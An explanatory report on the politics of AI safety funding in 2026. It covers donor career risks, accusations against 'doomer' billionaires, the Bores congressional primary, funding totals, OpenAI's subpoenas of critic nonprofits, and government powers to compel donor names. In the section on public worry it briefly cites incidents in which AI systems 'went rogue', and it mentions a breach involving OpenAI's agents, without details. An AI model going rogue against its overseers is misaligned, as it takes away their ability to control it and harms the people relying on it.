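Neyman warned donors about career risks in each of his appeals, but he thought most technical researchers should still give. He advised against it mainly for people specifically considering federal jobs and for people in AI policy who might want one within a few years. He saw little career risk for policy researchers who couldn't stand working under Trump. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, he also suggested that federal lobbyists consider waiting until Nancy Pelosi retired from the seat Wiener wanted, apparently because giving to one Democrat can cause trouble with others.

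Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Neyman's appeal for Bores, thought even this was too cautious. "Nobody cares," he wrote, arguing that people don't look up each other's donations. He pointed out that JD Vance became Trump's vice president after calling him an idiot. Another commenter, Dicentra, replied that people working in government had confirmed that the administration was illegally checking applicants' support for Democrats. Abramovitch softened his view by "maybe 20%", but maintained that most people overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially in the next three years.

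Dicentra's point is more relevant to people applying for jobs, although it too rests on private conversations. Vance's case is a poor guide to how agencies treat ordinary applicants, since Trump chose him personally and had political reasons to overlook the insults. But Abramovitch makes a good point about overestimated chances, and the forum post's writer largely agrees.

Some commenters thought openness could help a career. Abramovitch said a donor could easily defend a gift to Bores by explaining that he was one of the few politicians who took AI risk seriously. A commenter on the career-cost post suggested that some Republicans would respect a person who stood by their views more than one who had avoided donating for the sake of appearances. Others answered that Republican staffers make the same calculations about their own careers, and that a hiring manager is unlikely to reward a gift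 to the other party. Nobody gave an example of such a gift helping someone get a government job.

Caution about donating also hurts the politicians who take up AI safety. If everyone who understood the issue refused to donate, these politicians would face hostile super PACs without support from the people who most agree with them. The career-cost post argues that the government is unlikely to need more than 40 AI safety specialists while still being picky about whom it hires. It estimates that 40 is about 5% of the qualified people, which implies a pool of around 800. If all of them stopped donating to keep 40 eligible, the other 760 would hold back without any benefit to their careers. At $3,500 each, that could cost a single candidate about $2.7 million, more than ten times what Anthropic's employees gave Bores.

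This argument works only if the 40 can recognize themselves in advance. The writer thinks they can, because people who get good government jobs have usually spent six months to a year establishing themselves in policy circles first. However, the post about small gifts warns that donors may not realize they will later want such a job. By the time they do, they can't take back the gifts already on record.

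## The argument that "doomer billionaires" are behind AI safety politics

Opponents can use donors' names to discredit a whole movement as well as individuals. Their most common charge is that a few billionaire "doomers", a pejorative for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, have paid to make their cause look as if it has broad public support. The critics are largely right that a few donors fund most AI safety research and advocacy. They have much less evidence that the same donors are funding election campaigns, or that these donors caused the public's worries about AI.

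### How the charge developed

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked in congressional offices. The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Staff shape what lawmakers learn about a technical subject, so it was reasonable to ask who was paying them. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the culture clash over AI, described effective altruism as a movement "backed by tech billionaires" and mentioned observers who thought it had become a cult.

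In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. Weiss-Blatt had traced more than $1 billion for work on "existential risk" from AI to a small group of donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was by then in prison.

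### The attacks of September 2026

In early September 2026, millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction, often at 10% or 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the result an online panic. Much of the attention went to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

The administration responded the following week, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks again used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

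News outlets on the right focused on the donors. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) linked Moskovitz to what critics called a coordinated doomerism campaign and reported that Coefficient Giving was planning a $1 billion push on AI. Two days later, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation about Anthropic.

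Most of the officials' attacks were harder to test than Sacks's original charge because they were about beliefs rather than money. The Pentagon had its own quarrel with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. Forlini sees the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry before it turns into legislation.

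### The version from the left

Writers on the left thought Trump had picked a deserving target for the wrong reason. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than doomerism. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build.

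Academics debated this before 2026. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* describes how critics faulted one branch of the movement for indulging its donors' "techno-utopian fantasies". Longtermists believe protecting future generations should be a top priority.

Left and right agree that a few rich people have too much say over AI, but they disagree about what those people want. Sacks accuses them of holding AI back, while Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, points out that many of them are building it. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock market listing will bring the effective altruism movement billions of dollars. That label overstates the link, since Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had deep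 ties to the movement.

### What opponents said about Alex Bores

Leading the Future first attacked the beliefs of Bores's supporters. In January 2026 its spokesperson, Josh Vlasto, said Bores was pushing legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, then sent voters a mailer linking Bores to a better-known figure, Sam Bankman-Fried. According to MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, the mailer alleged that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress" and that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried himself.

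By May the network's main target was Anthropic. *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes Vlasto calling Bores "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors, "the Effective Altruist community" and "a network of dark money fringe tech groups". Vlasto added that anyone who thought backing Bores meant taking on billionaires was foolish or hadn't looked it up.

Bores's primary rivals used the part of this argument about companies and billionaires. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*, reported on a June 4 debate in which Micah Lasher said of Bores that Anthropic "is spending a million dollars to elect him" and that a "crypto billionaire" was spending $3.5 million. Jack Schlossberg said Bores's plan for regulating AI "is a dream come true" for tech companies. The broadcast then cut to commercials, including a Think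 Big ad that called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

Over five months, Bores's opponents had accused him of serving both people who fear AI and people who sell it. Both accusations can be true, because many of Anthropic's staff fear AI and sell it. But they give voters opposite reasons to worry, since a candidate who answers to doomers might regulate AI too harshly and one who answers to an AI company might write rules to suit it.

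Lasher was right about the crypto billionaire, Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who had pledged about $3.5 million. The million from Anthropic is harder to identify, because the company's gift couldn't pay for election work and Dario Amodei's $1 million wasn't public yet. Lasher may have meant an employee's large gift to a super PAC supporting Bores.

*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), published on the day of the primary, quoted Leading the Future's claim that Bores had support worth "$21 million across 5 dark-money super PACs". The term "dark-money" fits Jobs and Democracy, which got most of its money from a nonprofit with unnamed donors, but not Dream NYC, which named its large donor from Anthropic in its reports.

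Bores (2026) responded in an essay for The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. He listed Leading the Future's rich backers and called its spending against him "in its way, a credential". His campaign also mocked the mailers. A passage quoted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on an effective altruist forum, says they went to people "who have never heard the word 'doomer'" and wouldn't like it if they had.

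### The argument at its strongest

Suppose a member of Congress doesn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous. A fellow in the member's office thinks it is, a research institute has published a paper supporting that view, a think tank has drafted a bill, and a newspaper has run a worrying story by a reporter on a fellowship. The member counts these as four independent opinions, but if one foundation funded all four sources, they may be closer to a single opinion.

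In this example, a view that few people hold could look like a consensus without anyone lying or coordinating. The foundation only has to fund people who already share its view, while people with other views have no such patron and reach fewer lawmakers. Lawmakers might then pass rules that most voters don't want.

Parts of this example describe the field accurately. Some journalists, like the congressional fellows, have outside funding. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter, describes a fellowship run by the Tarbell Center that places reporters at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian for up to two years. The newsletter calls the result a "Billionaire-Backed AI Fear Factory", which assumes that the funding determines what the reporters write.

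People inside the field are also concerned about how few donors it has. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions for other funders, including what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. Chen worries that the field relies on those companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and that Tallinn and Moskovitz probably have much of their wealth in AI.

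The example assumes, however, that the four voices agree because of the money. Weiss-Blatt's earlier map listed hundreds of separate groups, and Roytburg points out that they use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt nonetheless concluded that this was "a top down" movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

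The main question is what grant recipients would say without the grants. A researcher who already feared AI before applying for a grant didn't adopt that opinion for the money. But the grant still gives that researcher time and an audience that a skeptic may lack, so critics can fairly say that donors influence which opinions lawmakers hear.

### What the $2.879 billion map counts

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the field's funding, totaling $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of that, or roughly $2 billion. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Moskovitz, so this is the best single piece of evidence that one donor dominates the field.

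The total is much less reliable than the ranking, because it mixes past grants, transfers and projections. Transfers can be counted twice: if a foundation gives $10 million to a smaller fund, which passes it on to a laboratory, the two payments add up to $20 million, although the laboratory has only $10 million to spend. Projections are money that nobody has given yet. Leaving out both would make the total more accurate, and could raise or lower Coefficient Giving's share.

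Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. That total isn't a measure of AI spending, because the movement also funds causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

The largest figures come from the Bull Moose Project, the conservative group that claimed 99.8% of certain donations went to Democrats. A New York Post article, quoted in the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, reports that the group found donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The article also says the donors gave $611 million to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organizations. If the $611 million is part of the $5.9 billion, about 90% of the spending went elsewhere. The blog post calls the article deceptive.

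| Total | What it includes | Does it measure election spending? |
|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion (Bull Moose Project) | Spending by donors around Coefficient Giving | No |
| $2.879 billion (Weiss-Blatt) | Past grants, transfers and projections | No |
| $1.25 billion (Pirate Wires) | One year of giving by six grantmakers | No |
| $48 million (Axios) | Spending on 2026 races by safety groups and individual donors, through mid-October | Yes |

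Weiss-Blatt's total is 60 times the $48 million that the safety side had spent on races. This means that nobody can use the map to show how much the donors spent on candidates. The ratio doesn't prove that the election money was trivial, because the map covers several years and the $48 million covers one election cycle.

Research grants differ from election money in size and in how the law lets recipients use them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents. That grant equals three-quarters of the safety side's spending on election races. But Redwood is a charity, so it can't use any of the money to support a candidate.

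The separation is incomplete, because some people who earn their living from such grants give part of their salaries to candidates, as one Redwood researcher has. The money is the researcher's to spend on anything, but the salary wouldn't exist without a donor who wanted more AI safety research.

A larger gap concerns the nonprofit Public First Action, which gave its super PACs $24.3 million without having to name its donors. Its co-founder Brad Carson said it had raised $30 million from "nongovernmental organizations" before Anthropic gave anything (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). This showed, as Carson intended, that the group wasn't an Anthropic tool, but those organizations may depend on the same philanthropists who fund the research. No public record confirms this or rules it out.

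### Whether donors created the public's worry

Defenders of AI safety politics reply that its views are popular. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In September, Forlini reported a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is no longer a minority view, but people who see a moderate risk don't necessarily support any particular law.

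Polls can't show where an opinion came from, so Sacks could say that the propaganda worked. But the gap he cites between China and the United States doesn't show the effect of "propaganda money" either, because the two countries differ in their news media, their economies and much else.

The worry also has simpler explanations. Sledge describes anger over data centers and the threat to jobs, which people can feel without having heard of effective altruism. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, attribute part of the backlash to a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. The September panic started with warnings from AI researchers, but some of them may well have had grants or jobs that Moskovitz's money helped fund. It would be hard to separate his influence from everything else that happened that year.

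The defenders' answers also don't fit together well. In 2025 Adelstein told Roytburg that most people were worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that billionaires discuss. If both he and the 2026 poll are right, many people have since come to share the donors' main concern. Sacks would expect this if the donors' message had spread, but we'd also expect it if people were responding to more capable and less predictable AI.

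Concern about AI doesn't yet decide many votes. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, even though its importance had risen more than any other issue's. The donors therefore have more influence over which AI policies reach Congress than majority support for their views would suggest.

Adelstein made one argument that doesn't depend on polls. He said that some wealthy people agree that AI is dangerous, but that this "isn't an argument against it". That is correct as a point about AI, but it doesn't answer a complaint about influence, since a donor can be right about the danger and still have more say than a democracy should allow.

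### Billionaires and employees on both sides

Many of the safety side's named donors are employees of AI companies, not billionaires. This rebuts the claim that Moskovitz pays for everything, but named individuals supplied only about 14% of what the Public First super PACs received. Nobody outside the Public First network knows how many of the donors to its nonprofit are billionaires.

The word "employee" can also mislead, because someone who can give a super PAC $999,900 is much richer than almost any voter. Larsen is a billionaire, and Amodei runs one of the world's most valuable companies. Their named gifts show that billionaires have a part in the movement, but not that a billionaire controls it.

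The difference between employees and billionaires will probably shrink. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) noted that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down. It estimated that stock market listings could free well over $100 billion that the companies' shareholders had pledged to philanthropy. Most of that money may go to charities that can't support candidates, but even 1% of $100 billion would be $1 billion, about 20 times what the safety side had spent on 2026 races by mid-October.

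The other common reply is that Leading the Future depends on billionaires too, since nearly all of its super PACs' money came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. In New York, Lasher complained about a crypto billionaire but had $10 million in backing from another billionaire, former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Carson told Brown and colleagues that the fight was between "two philosophical movements" and that "all of them have wealthy supporters".

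This shows that Leading the Future is poorly placed to complain about rich donors, but it doesn't refute the complaint, because two groups of billionaires can both have too much influence. Leading the Future can also point out that voters know who its main donors are, while Public First doesn't disclose most of its donors.

### How secrecy and disclosure both help the critics

When donors are anonymous, critics can speculate about who they are. When Vlasto said "dark money", nobody could show how much of the nonprofit's money came from Anthropic's allies, because the nonprofit wouldn't name its donors. Reporters had the same trouble. According to The Verge (2026), Politico had to ask two super PACs with links to Anthropic whether they were behind one pro-Bores campaign.

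Disclosure lets critics name specific donors. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, so anyone can add them up. A funder that publishes nothing may be missing from a map of the funding, which could make Coefficient Giving's share look larger than it is. After Anthropic announced its gifts, opponents described the whole network as Anthropic's.

Donors can't avoid the charge by giving either publicly or anonymously, but the risks differ. A named donor has to defend a known gift, while an anonymous donor leaves the entire movement open to guesses about who gave and why. Public records at least let the movement correct some exaggerations. For example, they show that most of the Public First super PAC's money came from Anthropic's staff, not from foundations. The movement can't use such records to answer claims about the nonprofit's money.

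### Whether the charge worked

As far as polls can show, national opinion didn't turn toward Trump's position after the September attacks. Forlini thought negative feeling about AI had grown since the attacks began. A single poll can't establish that the attacks backfired, because the extinction panic and the rogue AI incidents were in the news at the same time.

The attacks also didn't keep the administration from acting on AI risk. By mid-October a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk, according to Hashim and Irwin. The force asked Michael, who had called the push for AI safety dystopian a month earlier, to set up incident reporting, one of AI safety advocates' main demands.

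Bores's supporters thought the attacks helped him. *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), a Politico story, quotes Representative Pat Ryan saying the spending was "10x backfiring". Even a strategist who supported Lasher joked that the anti-Bores group might be secretly working with Bores. Nguyen reports that in the Bores campaign's polls, voters who had received negative information about him became more likely to vote for him. The campaign had a reason to share that result, and the negative information included attacks on his past job at the data company Palantir as well as on his donors.

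Public polls weaken the case that Bores rose because Leading the Future's attacks on him backfired, since Lasher, whom the group wasn't attacking, rose even faster. In March, Leading the Future's poll had Schlossberg at 23%, George Conway at 13%, Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By May, an Emerson College poll had Lasher two points ahead of Bores. Lasher then won with 39%.

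The loss doesn't prove that the charge worked, either. The two AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, and a broader count by WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put spending by AI and tech groups above $29 million. Voters saw ads about Bores's donors, his job at Palantir and his AI law, and many ads praising him. Lasher had Bloomberg's $10 million and the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and prediction markets had favored him since March. He also supported much the same AI rules, so voters who cared about AI safety could vote for him and still support it.

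Other races don't clearly show whether support from safety donors hurts candidates. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Public First had backed candidates in 11 races by that point, and all of them except Bores had won. This suggests that such support doesn't usually make a candidate lose, but both AI networks tend to back incumbents, who win most of the time. Scott Wiener had similar donors to Bores and won in November, after Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him, but he was also a well-known state senator running in the city he already represented.

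## Subpoenas and official inquiries into who funds AI safety groups

Public First Action has its donors' names on file, though its critics can only guess who they are. A court, a congressional committee or a tax auditor can still demand a nonprofit's records, even if the rules let it leave donors out of public reports. The first big demand of this kind in AI politics came from a company, OpenAI, which tried in 2025 to find out who was funding several nonprofits that had criticized it.

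### What OpenAI asked for

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional for-profit business. During the lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed groups that weren't parties to it. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and in a federal case a lawyer can issue one without asking the judge first.

At least seven nonprofits had received a subpoena from OpenAI by mid-October 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) lists them as Encode, The Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Ekō. Not all of them are AI safety groups, but all had criticized OpenAI's restructuring.

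The subpoena to Encode contained nine requests, which thezvi reprinted in full in the AI newsletter *OpenAI #15*. One was for documents about any donation from Musk or entities connected to him. The next was for records showing every funder Encode had ever had, with the amount and date of each contribution. Another was for all its documents about SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode was then helping to pass. The Midas Project, which has one employee, got a similar demand for all its funding sources.

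### OpenAI's reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Kwon gave a similar reason for the other subpoenas, saying that several groups had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

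The groups denied that Musk was funding them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the organization had never spoken to him. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, pointed out that its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty". The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him. (The Future of Life Institute does have a known historical link, since Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015.)

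Some of OpenAI's evidence was poor. It suspected a connection to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who own the house said they had named the company after the street's former name.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. It had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment, and secret payments from him to its critics could have been evidence of that. But the request about Musk's donations already covered this. A list of every other donor would have revealed who was funding OpenAI's critics, but nothing about Musk.

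Kwon answered that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate. That is true of many lawsuits between large companies, but a nonprofit with one to three employees may not know that it can refuse, or may not be able to pay someone to negotiate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such tactics might be appropriate between corporate giants but were "really oppressive" when aimed at small nonprofits.

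Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later with several of the groups, added that Encode's brief already included funding information. This only partly answers Kwon, because a brief and the organization that files it can have different funders. Page's stronger point was that three of the subpoenaed groups (The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) had filed no brief in the case.

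### What the judge decided

The court at first let OpenAI investigate Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. In an order of July 9, 2025, the court called the offer relevant to the first phase of the case, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI*. In August the judge reconsidered, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (the stage of a lawsuit when each side gathers evidence) that OpenAI was attempting. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that by the end of the month a magistrate judge had postponed further discovery about the offer and any part Meta and Mark Zuckerberg had played in it.

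This ruling concerned Musk's offer, not the nonprofits' donors, though critics often cite it as a ruling against the nonprofit subpoenas. It shows that the court thought OpenAI was reading its permission too broadly. The subpoenas continued after the ruling, and the Future of Life Institute received one on October 2.

No judge is known to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to name their funders. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said it wasn't funded by Musk. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI "have not said anything since" (*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, 2025). Kwon later wrote that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. The case went to trial, and Musk was testifying by the end of April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026).

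### What the subpoenas cost the groups

After resisting the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Without them, a three-person group might have found it cheaper to give up its donor list than to defend it.

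The subpoenas put other people at risk besides donors. The Midas Project had helped publish a long report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and its subpoena covered records of those conversations. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company over the subpoenas, saying he did so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". An OpenAI employee who had quietly given to one of these groups could have had their name delivered to the company's lawyers.

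### The privilege that can protect a donor list

A group that receives a subpoena in a federal lawsuit can object in writing. The side that sent the subpoena must then drop the request, negotiate, or ask a judge to order the group to comply. If OpenAI had gone to a judge, Encode could have relied on a First Amendment privilege that grew out of *NAACP v. Alabama*. The privilege applies even when a private company wants donors' names, because a court would be forcing the group to hand them over.

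Federal courts in California follow the two-step test that the Ninth Circuit set out in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8 wanted internal messages from the campaign that had sponsored it. The sponsors objected, and the appeals court protected their private discussions of strategy.

1. **The group must show a likely harm to its freedom of association.** It needs evidence that disclosure would lead to harassment, cause members to leave, discourage new ones, or otherwise deter people from taking part. This threshold is fairly low. In *Perry*, statements from campaign insiders that they would be less willing to participate or speak frankly were enough.
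2. **The other side must show that its need outweighs that harm.** The information must be highly relevant to the case, which is stricter than the ordinary standard for discovery. The request must also be carefully tailored, and the information must not be available elsewhere.

Encode would probably have defeated the request for the names of all its funders. It could have argued that disclosure might lead donors who work in AI to stop giving, and OpenAI would have struggled to explain why it needed the names of people with no connection to Musk. The narrower request about Musk's own donations was much easier to justify, although OpenAI could also have asked Musk, who was already a party to the case.

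A judge can also order that only the lawyers see a donor list. The court in *Perry* thought such an order would reduce the harm but not eliminate it, since donors may fear the opposing side more than they fear the public.

This privilege is more useful to AI safety groups than the exemption from campaign finance disclosure. In a lawsuit, the harm to the group only has to outweigh one litigant's need for the names, which may be small, rather than the public's interest in knowing who funds campaigns.

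If someone sued over an alleged straw donor scheme, the true donor's identity would be the central question, so a judge might well order the group to reveal it. The donor depends on the group to object, and may not know that anyone has asked for their name.

### Congress and the groups that oppose data centers

In September 2026 two House Republicans asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate nonprofits that they link to the Chinese Communist Party. Jason Smith chairs the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, and John Moolenaar chairs the select committee on China. They alleged that the groups had spread disinformation against building US data centers, according to *Congressional Investigations* (2026), a tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. In April the two chairmen had sent a similar request about political activity by China-linked groups.

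Smith's own investigation centers on Neville Roy Singham, an American former tech executive who lives in Shanghai, and three left-wing organizations he funds: BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum. The House Ways and Means Committee said Singham and his wife had reportedly given one organization more than $20 million through shell companies and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The charity makes the grants in its own name, so the recipient's records may not show whose money it was.

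The committee first asked the groups for financial records, then issued subpoenas in July that covered contributions from foreign nationals. It rejected the groups' legal objections, saying the First Amendment does not "categorically shield an organization from congressional inquiry". In October it appeared to threaten to question their staff under oath. By June, a federal grand jury had reportedly begun issuing subpoenas in a separate criminal investigation, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith* (2026).

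These groups are a different target from the AI safety donors discussed so far. Smith told NOTUS, in *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, that China wanted to slow American AI by stirring up protests against data centers. AI safety groups mainly want rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and many of their donors work for those companies. (Even on data centers, Smith's theory explains little. Roughly seven in ten Americans oppose having one built near them, and critics of the inquiry point to utility bills.)

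ICNL's tracker lists no inquiry aimed at Coefficient Giving, Public First Action or their donors in its entries from June 4 to October 13, 2026. News coverage of Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to mention one either. These sources don't cover confidential inquiries, such as an IRS audit or a grand jury investigation, or any that began later.

Still, the two targets could become harder to distinguish. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee raised concerns with the FBI about foreign campaigns against AI development in general, not just data centers. In September the House Science Committee asked environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, for records about their foreign funders, because of those funders' possible influence on AI and energy policy. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, is Estonian. Foreigners can lawfully fund research and advocacy in the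 United States, though not election campaigns. So a committee that wanted to examine AI safety money could also start by asking about foreign influence.

A congressional subpoena would also be harder to resist than OpenAI's were. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a nonprofit that ran coffeehouses for soldiers who opposed the Vietnam War. The group argued that the records would reveal its donors. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to block the subpoena because the Constitution protects lawmakers from lawsuits over their legislative work. A group that receives such a subpoena can refuse and raise the First Amendment as a defense, but it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. If the committee subpoenas the group's bank instead, the group may not get the chance to refuse.

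### What the IRS could collect and pass on

The IRS must keep donors' names confidential if it obtains them in an audit. However, the chair of the House Ways and Means Committee can request any taxpayer's return and audit information, and the committee can then vote to send it to the full House. The committee, then controlled by Democrats, used this power in December 2022 to release six years of Donald Trump's tax returns.

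The committee couldn't get the names of Public First Action's donors this way unless the IRS had already collected them in an audit. Charities still report their large donors to the IRS, so this route exposes donors to AI safety research more than donors to a group that funds election work.

Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for the president, cabinet members and certain other senior officials to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. The law doesn't cover members of Congress, so Smith and Moolenaar could lawfully name groups in a letter.

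In a September 2 letter, two Democratic members of the Senate Finance Committee, Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, questioned whether the administration was respecting this law (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They cited a New York Post report that Treasury officials were drawing up plans to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning nonprofits and wanted much of the work done before the midterm elections. The organizations named included the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, but no AI safety group. The senators relied on that report and wrote conditionally, so their letter isn't independent evidence that the plan existed.

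Revoking a tax exemption is also slow. Nina Olson, who directs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that the IRS would probably have to link the anti-data-center groups to terrorism to revoke their exemptions. That may be the fastest way, but the IRS can also revoke an exemption after an ordinary audit, for example if a group did too much campaign work.

### Who can compel donors' names

State attorneys general can also demand documents. In August 2026 the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used a consumer protection law to demand them from OpenAI. An attorney general could use a similar law against a nonprofit suspected of misleading its donors. After *Bonta*, the state would need a reason to investigate that particular group.

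| Who wants the names | What they can demand | Main protection for donors | Could the names become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party to a lawsuit | Records relevant to its claims or defenses | The group can object, and a judge weighs the associational privilege | Yes, in court filings, unless the judge seals them |
| A congressional committee | Records connected to possible legislation | Courts rarely block the demand in advance; the group can refuse and risk contempt | Yes, the committee can publish them |
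| The IRS | Names that it needs for an audit | Tax confidentiality, and the ban on audits requested by senior officials | Rarely, but a congressional tax committee can obtain and release them |
| A state attorney general | Records relevant to an investigation under state law | A court challenge based on *Bonta* or state law | Yes, if the state files a lawsuit or releases them |

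## Enforcement and proposed changes to the rules

The FEC can also demand a nonprofit's donor records, but only if four commissioners vote to investigate. It hasn't had four commissioners since April 30, 2025. Donors and committees must still follow the disclosure rules, and nearly all keep filing, but the agency can't punish anyone who doesn't.

### The commission without a quorum

The FEC is supposed to have six commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Allen Dickerson's departure in April 2025 left it with three, and Trey Trainor's that October left two, both Democrats. *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (2026) called this the longest period without a quorum in the agency's history. Without a quorum, the FEC can't open investigations, resolve enforcement cases or audits, impose fines, write rules, issue advisory opinions or take part in most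 lawsuits.

Its staff still publish campaign finance reports, check them for errors and accept complaints. The AI networks' filings therefore kept going online, and analysts could question Jobs and Democracy about its late reports even though nobody could fine it. (Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* wrongly describes the agency as closed since October 2025, apparently confusing the lost quorum with that fall's government shutdown.)

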